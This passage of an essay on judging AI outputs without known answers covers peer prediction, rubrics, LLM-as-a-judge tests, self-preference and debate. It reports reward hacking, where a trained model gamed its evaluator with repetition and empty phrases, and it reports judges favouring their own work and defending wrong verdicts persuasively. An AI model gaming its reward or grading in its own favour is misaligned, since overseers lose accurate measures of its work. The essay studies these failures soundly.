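whatever t is. But if the system answers 10% and 90%, the lower limit is zero. The answers fit together perfectly, yet if the true chance is 70%, as in the earlier example, each is off by 60 points.

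Consistent answers can be wrong because they share a false assumption. A system that ignores the tall building across the road will underestimate the wind in every answer. A system may also adapt its later answers to its earlier ones. Bowman and colleagues noticed that their assistant tended to stay consistent with its first mistake, so questioning it further in the same conversation could make a wrong answer look better supported. Asking each question in a new conversation keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones, but it doesn't remove a shared false assumption.

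Consistency is still useful evidence. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) found that more consistent forecasting systems tended to be more accurate. That link could weaken if developers train systems to be consistent, because a system can pass the checks without learning anything about the world. In Wen and Zhong's experiment, training on approval made the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

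### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how accurate raters are without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene published a standard method in 1979. Medical researchers use the same idea, called latent class analysis, to assess tests for diseases that no available test can identify with certainty. They treat each patient's true state as hidden (latent) and look for the error rates that best explain the pattern of test results.

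Three engineers are enough to show how it works. Suppose each judges whether designs are sound, is equally accurate on sound and unsound ones, and makes mistakes independently of the others. Let aᵢ be the accuracy of engineer i, and let cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. Two engineers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)

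2 × agreement − 1 = cᵢcⱼ

Suppose engineers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of designs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves

c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so c₁ = 0.8, and engineer 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for engineer 2 and 70% for engineer 3. The calculation assumes that the engineers do better than guessing, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement.

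The method fails when raters share errors. Suppose the engineers are responding to how tidy the drawings are. They judge tidiness correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and tidiness matches soundness in 60% of designs. They agree exactly as often as before, so the calculation gives the same three accuracies, but these now measure how well the engineers judge tidiness. They are right about soundness only 58%, 56% and 54% of the time.

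Verdicts from three raters can't show whether the raters' mistakes are independent. Three yes-or-no verdicts form eight possible patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The full model uses all seven to estimate two error rates for each rater, one for sound designs and one for unsound designs, plus the share of designs that are sound. A fourth rater raises the total to 15 numbers and nine unknowns, which may be enough to detect two raters who copy each other. But a fourth rater won't help if all four respond to tidiness, because the model will still fit perfectly.

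In Dong's study, all 12 experts missed the same error. One video placed DNA replication in prophase I, a stage of cell division, but replication happens before division begins. The experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Anyone estimating accuracy from agreement would have counted these as 12 correct verdicts.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that different latent class models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different estimates of accuracy. It advises reporting the results of several models with different assumptions. For the engineers, one model would assume independent mistakes and another would allow for a shared habit, and the city would see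 how far apart the estimates are.

### Paying raters to be honest

Raters who get a flat fee have little reason to look closely. Paying them whenever they agree makes this worse, because they can all earn the maximum by approving everything. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that try to make honest answers pay best even though nobody can check them. One rule, which Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013, subtracts the agreement that would have happened anyway:

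payment = agreement on the same design − agreement on different designs

The second term compares one rater's verdict on a design with a colleague's verdict on some other design. Suppose the raters are engineers 1 and 2, half of the designs are sound, and half of the drawings show a sunset:

| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same design | Agreement on different designs | Average payment |
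|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 74% | 50% | 0.24 |
| One answers honestly, one always approves | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always approve | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One answers honestly, one reports the opposite of her opinion | 26% | 50% | −0.24 |
| Both approve only drawings with a sunset | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If engineer 1 expects engineer 2 to be honest, she earns the most by being honest too. But both would earn twice as much if they ignored the structure and reported the sunset, which is easier to see and causes no disagreement. They don't need to conspire, because raters who notice that obvious features earn more will gradually start reporting them. The rule rewards information that raters have in common, whether or not it is about quality.

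Language models have made it possible to apply the idea to written reviews, even though two people almost never use the same words. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Xu and colleagues use a language model to estimate how much one review helps to predict another review of the same paper, and base the reviewer's score on the improvement. On reviews from a machine learning conference, average scores distinguished human reviews from GPT-4's, and GPT-4's from GPT-3.5's. A high score doesn't prove that a review is right, because reviews by people who share a prejudice would also help to predict one another.

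If the city can check some answers itself, it may not need peer prediction. Xi Alice Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that paying raters according to occasional spot checks can work better, because raters then have no reason to coordinate on an answer that takes little effort.

### A small answer key

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested how much a few known answers help in training. They trained a small language model on school mathematics problems and based its reward on an evaluator's confidence that each answer was correct. The evaluator was the same model and did not see the right answers. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the right answers.

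When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its answer over and over, or to add empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators did not prevent the collapse, because the model found phrases that most of them accepted. The estimates from agreement failed because of the same weakness.

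Accuracy stayed stable when Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator an answer key for 10% of the problems, and fell only slightly when the key covered 1%.

The form of the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "yes", so a confident "no" was very costly. Suppose empty phrases raise that probability from 95% to 99% when the evaluator can't check the answer, but a wrong answer gets only 0.1% when it can. With known answers to 1% of problems, the average effects per problem are

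gain from unchecked problems = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.04

loss from checked problems = 0.01 × ln(0.99/0.001) ≈ 0.07

so empty phrases no longer pay. If the reward were the probability itself, the gain would still be about 0.04 but the loss only 0.01, and the trick would pay after all. These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that rare checks need heavy penalties.

The checked problems were also of the same kind as the others, so the model couldn't treat them differently. A city can check ramps and beams, but it has no answer key for beauty. A system trained with a key for only the ramps and beams could learn to calculate those correctly and still flatter residents about everything else. An experiment with small models and school mathematics also doesn't show that checking 1% would be enough for harder tasks.

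An answer key can also correct ratings, without any assumption about planted errors. Suppose residents approve 75% of 1,000 real designs, and an engineer checks a random 100 of them. She finds that 56 are sound, while residents approved 78 of the same 100. The sample happened to contain slightly more popular designs than average, so the city adjusts for that:

estimated share of sound designs = 0.56 + (0.75 − 0.78) = 0.53

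Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. A refined version makes the adjustment smaller when ratings are a poor guide to quality, so if the raters are useless, the city gets the engineer's own figure. In Fiedler's simulations, this version remained reliable when raters were poor, while the formula for planted errors did not. However, the engineer needs a new sample for every system.

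The sample of designs that the engineer checks has to be random. Showing her only the designs on which two judges disagree would save her time, but it would miss any that both judges got wrong. Suppose residents and an approval model disagree on 100 of the 1,000 designs, and the engineer finds that the residents were right about 60 of them. If the city assumes that both judges were right about the other 900, it will report that residents are 96% accurate. If both were wrong about a fifth of those 900, the true figure is 78%. The FDA warns against checking only the disagreements, a practice known as discrepant resolution, and says that at least some of the cases where the judges agree need checking too.

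An answer key may contain mistakes. Fox and colleagues examined 98 medical notes, written by clinicians, that other researchers had treated as the correct answers when grading AI systems. They compared the notes, which came from two collections, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

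### What rubrics catch and what they miss

A rubric is a partial answer key, because somebody decides in advance what a good output must contain. This helps most with omissions. A reviewer can answer "Is there a step-free route?" more easily than "Is anything missing?" because she knows what to look for. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges noticed more omissions when they first listed the facts a note should contain and then looked for each one. Even so, the two best methods caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions.

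Rubrics are much weaker against errors that nobody anticipated. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one error into each of a set of AI-written answers to medical questions. The errors were of 13 kinds, including wrong doses, invented studies and missed contraindications. An AI grader then scored the original and altered answers using the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. Clinicians had written the rubrics for two of them. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score.

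Farrow and colleagues measured how often the rubric scored the original answer higher than the faulty one, counting a tie as half. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. Guessing would give 0.5, and the highest result on any benchmark was 0.599. On that benchmark, the rubric scored the original answer higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error.

The original answers may have contained errors already, but this can't explain why adding another so rarely lowered the score. Clinicians who reviewed 117 of the pairs said in 80% of their reviews that the added error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which were among the errors that rubrics were worst at detecting.

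In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues found that the useful criteria were those that named a specific fact. When they removed these from a detailed rubric, its score on hard cases fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Broad criteria such as "the answer is accurate" leave the grader to find the error without help. If a rubric for the square required only that the canopy provide shade at noon, a canopy with a beam half as thick as it should be would pass.

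Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added each kind of error to the rubric as a criterion. This caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments, but it also led the grader to reject genuine studies, especially recent ones. Second, they broke each answer into separate claims and searched for evidence on each. For pairs that the rubric had scored equally, this method flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and without an independent check nobody knows how many of those claims were real errors.

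A city can test its own rubric in the same way. An engineer who hasn't seen the rubric plants errors in some designs, and the city checks whether those designs score lower. If she had seen the rubric, she might unconsciously plant the errors it covers.

### Reporting agreement as agreement

Medical statisticians have faced a similar problem for decades, because some diseases have no definitive test. For tests that give a yes-or-no result, the FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends that developers use a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the truth, if one exists. If it is too expensive to use on every patient, they should use it on some and adjust the estimates. If none exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one, but it should do so independently of the new test's results.

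Dong's study shows why reference scores should be set independently of the AI judge being checked. A single researcher set them after reading the AI's comments. The AI's scores differed from the researcher's by 0.55 points on average, and by 0.85 from the average scores of experts who had not seen its comments. Dong and colleagues report both figures and treat the second as the main comparison with human raters.

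If nobody can construct a reference standard, the FDA's guidance is that developers should report agreement instead of accuracy, because "two tests could agree and both be wrong." Developers do the same arithmetic as for sensitivity and specificity, but they call the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". They should also publish the full table of results and say what they compared the new test with.

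The FDA also discourages reporting overall agreement alone, because it can be high even when one of the two figures is very low. The two planners who each accepted 80% of 200 designs agreed on 71% of them overall, but they agreed on 82% of the designs the first planner accepted and only 27.5% of those the first planner rejected. Under the FDA's rule, the city would publish the 82% and 27.5% figures with the table used to calculate them. It would not call either planner accurate, because the 131 designs that both accepted could all have the same weak beam.

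## Can AI systems judge in place of people, or help them judge?

The FDA's distinction between agreement and accuracy also applies when one of the two planners is a program. A city with 5,000 drawings can't pay residents to look at them all, so it may use an AI judge, a language model that answers the same question as the residents. To validate the judge, the city has it and the residents rate the same sample of drawings, then measures how often the judge's ratings agree with the residents'.

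High agreement with the residents can't show that an AI judge is better than they are. Suppose a panel of residents votes on whether canopy designs are sound, and the majority is right on 90% of them. A judge that copies the majority agrees with it every time, while a perfect judge agrees only 90% of the time. A judge with 90% agreement could be right on as few as 80% of designs, if it disagrees only where the majority is right, or as many as 100%, if it disagrees only where the majority is wrong.

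### The alternative annotator test

Even a judge that only has to be as good as a person needs a pass mark. People disagree with one another, so 70% agreement might be poor on one task and the best anyone could do on another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set the pass mark by comparing the judge with individual raters. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

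1. Leave out one resident. For each drawing, check whether her rating or the judge's is closer to the ratings of the remaining residents.
2. Calculate the share of drawings on which the judge does at least as well as she does, ρ(judge), and the share on which she does at least as well as the judge, ρ(resident). Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ(judge) is significantly greater than ρ(resident) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
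4. Repeat this for every resident, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose residents 1 and 2 accept a drawing, resident 3 rejects it, and the judge accepts it. With resident 3 left out, the judge does better than resident 3 because it matches both of the other residents and she matches neither. With resident 1 left out, she and the judge tie because both match resident 2 but not resident 3.

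Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. With the value for experts, a judge that does at least as well as an expert on 70% of items can pass even if the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%. When they varied ε for four models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed with ε above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05. With the suggested values and the right prompt, at least one of the six models they tested passed on nine of the ten datasets.

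A judge can also do well by matching how often people give each score. Among the summaries that divided the SummEval panels, experts gave 89% a 5 for factual consistency. Mistral-v3, a small model, also gave mostly 5s and passed on this criterion, while stronger models failed. Across all four criteria, its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare scores more weight to prevent this.

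They also prove that a judge gets the highest possible score by always reproducing the majority vote or, for numerical ratings, the average. A judge that noticed a weak beam all the raters had missed would lose points for it. The test is designed to show whether the judge is an acceptable alternative to one more rater from the same pool.

Calderon's test requires the same people to rate many of the same items, which is rare when hundreds of residents each rate a few drawings. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement by drawing three human ratings per item, replacing one with the judge's, and measuring how Krippendorff's alpha changes. The judge passes if there is enough evidence that disagreement, 1 − α, rises by less than 10%. They tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and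 dataset (35%). Using the best prompting method for each combination raised this to 95 (47%), but that figure is somewhat inflated because the best methods were chosen after seeing the results.

Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion. One set of photographs had known labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test passed the accurate judges. Eight of the nine judge-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

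Passing the test means little if people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had a lower alpha than that. Agreement may well be too low for the test when a city asks people which of two squares they like better.

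### How well do judges agree with people?

Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader for the professional tasks in GDPval. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than experts agreed with one another. Random choices would score 56% on the experts' measure, so that gap is about a third of the distance between guessing and expert agreement. OpenAI published the grader as a cheaper option but still recommends human experts.

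*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI judges with human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. People chose the better answer or called a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the verdicts. Always giving the most common verdict for each language and criterion would have matched 66.0%, and the other 11 judges did worse than that.

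This is partly because people called a tie on 95% of the safety comparisons, while the AI judges tended to pick a winner. On a measure that gives wins, losses and ties equal weight, nine judges beat the simple rule. Only one person labelled each pair before a colleague reviewed it, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The strongest judges in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

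Asking an AI judge to explain its verdict doesn't reliably reveal its mistakes, because the explanation can argue coherently for the wrong verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the judges' explanations without the answers they referred to. When a judge's verdict contradicted the human one, readers could tell which verdict the explanation supported 87% of the time, and it was the human verdict in only 2% of cases.

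Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal its mistakes either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two models small enough to run on an ordinary computer score 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, and were on average 23 and 10 points too high.

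The average correlation between any two of the nine people was 0.967, which is unusually high, so noise in the human ratings can't explain the gap. Both judges are weak by current standards, but the distinction doesn't depend on their strength. Giving the same answer twice suggests that a person has a settled view, but a program can repeat an arbitrary answer just as easily.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

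A resident may think a drawing could reasonably count as safe or unsafe, depending on what "safe" means. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", she has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forced answers like this can lead a city to choose the wrong AI judge, because people and AI systems resolve such doubts differently.

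Suppose residents consider 30% of designs clearly safe, 30% clearly unsafe and 40% arguable. When they have to choose, they call the arguable ones safe. Judge A agrees with the residents about which designs are arguable, and about the rest, but calls the arguable ones unsafe when forced to choose. Judge B considers none of the designs arguable.

| | Clearly safe | Arguable | Clearly unsafe | Called safe when forced to choose |
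|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Judge B | 70% | 0% | 30% | 70% |

When forced to choose one verdict per design, judge B agrees with the residents every time and judge A only 60% of the time. But if the city wants to send back every design that someone could reasonably call unsafe, the residents and judge A would each send back 70%, and judge B only 30%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of forced choices is enough to determine which verdicts raters consider defensible, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when in doubt.

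Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing an AI judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. They reported that judges chosen by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by their own method, which asks raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In an example on toxic comments, the best judge came near the bottom of the standard ranking. The datasets recorded only the single answer each person had been forced to choose, so the researchers had to simulate which other answers those people would have accepted. The 31% therefore suggests how bad the problem can get, but it doesn't measure the usual effect.

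The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" option with a clear rule for using it. If the city has already collected forced choices, it can collect both forced choices and answers that allow "maybe" for a small sample, then use these to adjust the rest. In the experiments, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as having both kinds of answer for every item.

### Order and self-preference

An AI judge may prefer an answer because of where it appears. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the 12 AI judges gave the same verdict only 65% of the time on average. In 15% of cases the judge chose the first answer in both orders, and in 4% it chose the second in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 kept about 87% of their verdicts. On most criteria, the human annotators also favoured the first answer in about 60% of the comparisons that had a winner, though the better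 answers may have come first more often.

The city can remove the effect of order by running every comparison both ways and treating reversed verdicts as ties. This doesn't remove the effect of an answer's own features, such as its length. AI judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and people chose it 60.2% of the time. On overall quality, the gap between them was nine points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

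AI judges may also favour their own work, which is especially a risk if the city uses the same model to draw squares and grade them. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge's mistakes can also look like favouritism, since a model that gets a hard problem wrong will often fail to recognise the right answer. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time. If it also prefers a similar model's wrong answer 35% of the time, only the five-point difference is self-preference.

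*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how an AI judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names hardly helped, and showing them reduced the bias by about 8%. The judges seem to favour the kind of answer they would write, whether or not they know who wrote it.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Their judges scored selections instead of written text, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. The two results are compatible if self-preference comes from both the label and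 the style and ideas of a written answer, since hiding names removes only the label.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges only had to check items on a rubric, and it was stronger for answers that a judge correctly identified as its own. Choosing another model from the same company as the judge may not help either. The medical judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own. In Mikhailov's results, however, GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but marked down those of the older GPT-4 by 7.

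### Critiques and debate

An AI system that isn't good enough to replace a rater may still help her. The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which the system points out a specific fault for her to check. For example, she may never notice that a beam is too thin, but once the system points it out, she can look up the load it must carry.

Critiques also contain false alarms. Suppose raters alone catch 44% of unsound designs and reject 10% of sound ones, like the experts who looked for planted errors. A critic identifies the fault in 80% of unsound designs, and raters who had missed it accept the criticism 70% of the time. They now catch

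0.44 + 0.56 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 75%

But the critic also invents a fault in 30% of sound designs, and raters believe it 40% of the time. They now wrongly reject

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 21%

If more than about 74% of the designs are sound, the critic causes more wrong verdicts than it prevents. The critic may still be worth using, because approving an unsafe canopy is worse than rejecting a safe one.

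In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers tested whether an AI critic could help people find bugs in computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer that didn't exist.

A person's review can also make a good AI judge worse. Suppose an engineer reviews an AI's yes-or-no verdicts and, again like the experts in the planted-error study, overrules 44% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. If the AI is right a share c of the time, the final accuracy is

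0.9c + 0.44(1 − c)

The reviewer raises the accuracy of an AI that is right 70% of the time to 76%, but lowers the accuracy of one that is right 90% of the time to 85%. Her review helps only if the AI is right less than about 81% of the time. A city that adds human review for safety should therefore measure how often the reviewer corrects the AI's mistakes and how often she overturns its right answers, and measure both again when it changes the AI.

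In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. If one system claims that the canopy will shelter the square, the other has a reason to mention the tall building across the road. The judge doesn't have to know about wind in advance, but she must be able to recognise the better argument.

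*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports the best-known positive result. Language models debated questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Much of that gain could come from seeing quotations, which a program checked against the story. Debaters arguing about a square that hasn't been built have no comparable text to quote about how it will turn out.

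In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that people who read arguments for two competing answers, with a round of rebuttals, were about as accurate as people who read no arguments.

Debate may still be safer than a single adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about Covid-19 after hearing either two AI systems argue opposite sides or one system argue for one side. Accuracy was about 10% higher with debate, and people who began with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics. A single persuasive adviser misled the readers in Wen's experiment, though Bowman's participants gained from an unreliable assistant they could question.

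### When does a second judge add information?

A second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Suppose a resident and an AI each judge 80% of designs correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of designs and are correct on about 94% of those. But if both misjudge the same 15% of designs, they agree on 90% and are correct on only about 83% of those. Agreement in the second case is only slightly more reliable than the resident's judgement alone, even though the higher agreement rate makes the pair look more trustworthy.

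AI judges often make the same mistakes. The five best judges in Mikhailov's study agreed with one another more than with people (average kappas of 0.46 and 0.28). On 9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human verdict was different. Their majority vote was no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Judges from different companies agreed with one another about as much as judges from the same company, so adding a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a more independent verdict.

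The judge should also make different mistakes from the system it is judging. If a model overlooks the tall building when it designs the canopy, it will probably overlook it again when it grades or critiques the design. A wind simulation or a resident who knows the corner could catch that mistake. To measure how much the mistakes overlap, the city can have an engineer check a random sample of designs for faults, then count how many the judge misses and how many of those the residents also miss.

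Finally, the judge is informative only if nobody has optimised the system against it. Otherwise the system may have learned to get higher scores without doing better work, as one did by using empty phrases in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. Selection causes a milder version of this problem, so a judge that picks the best of 100 drawings shouldn't also give the winner its final score. In one GDPval experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts at each task and also gave the system a more careful prompt. Human experts then graded the results, and the win rate rose by five points. If GPT-5 had also done the grading, the win rate would probably have risen even if the work had been no better.
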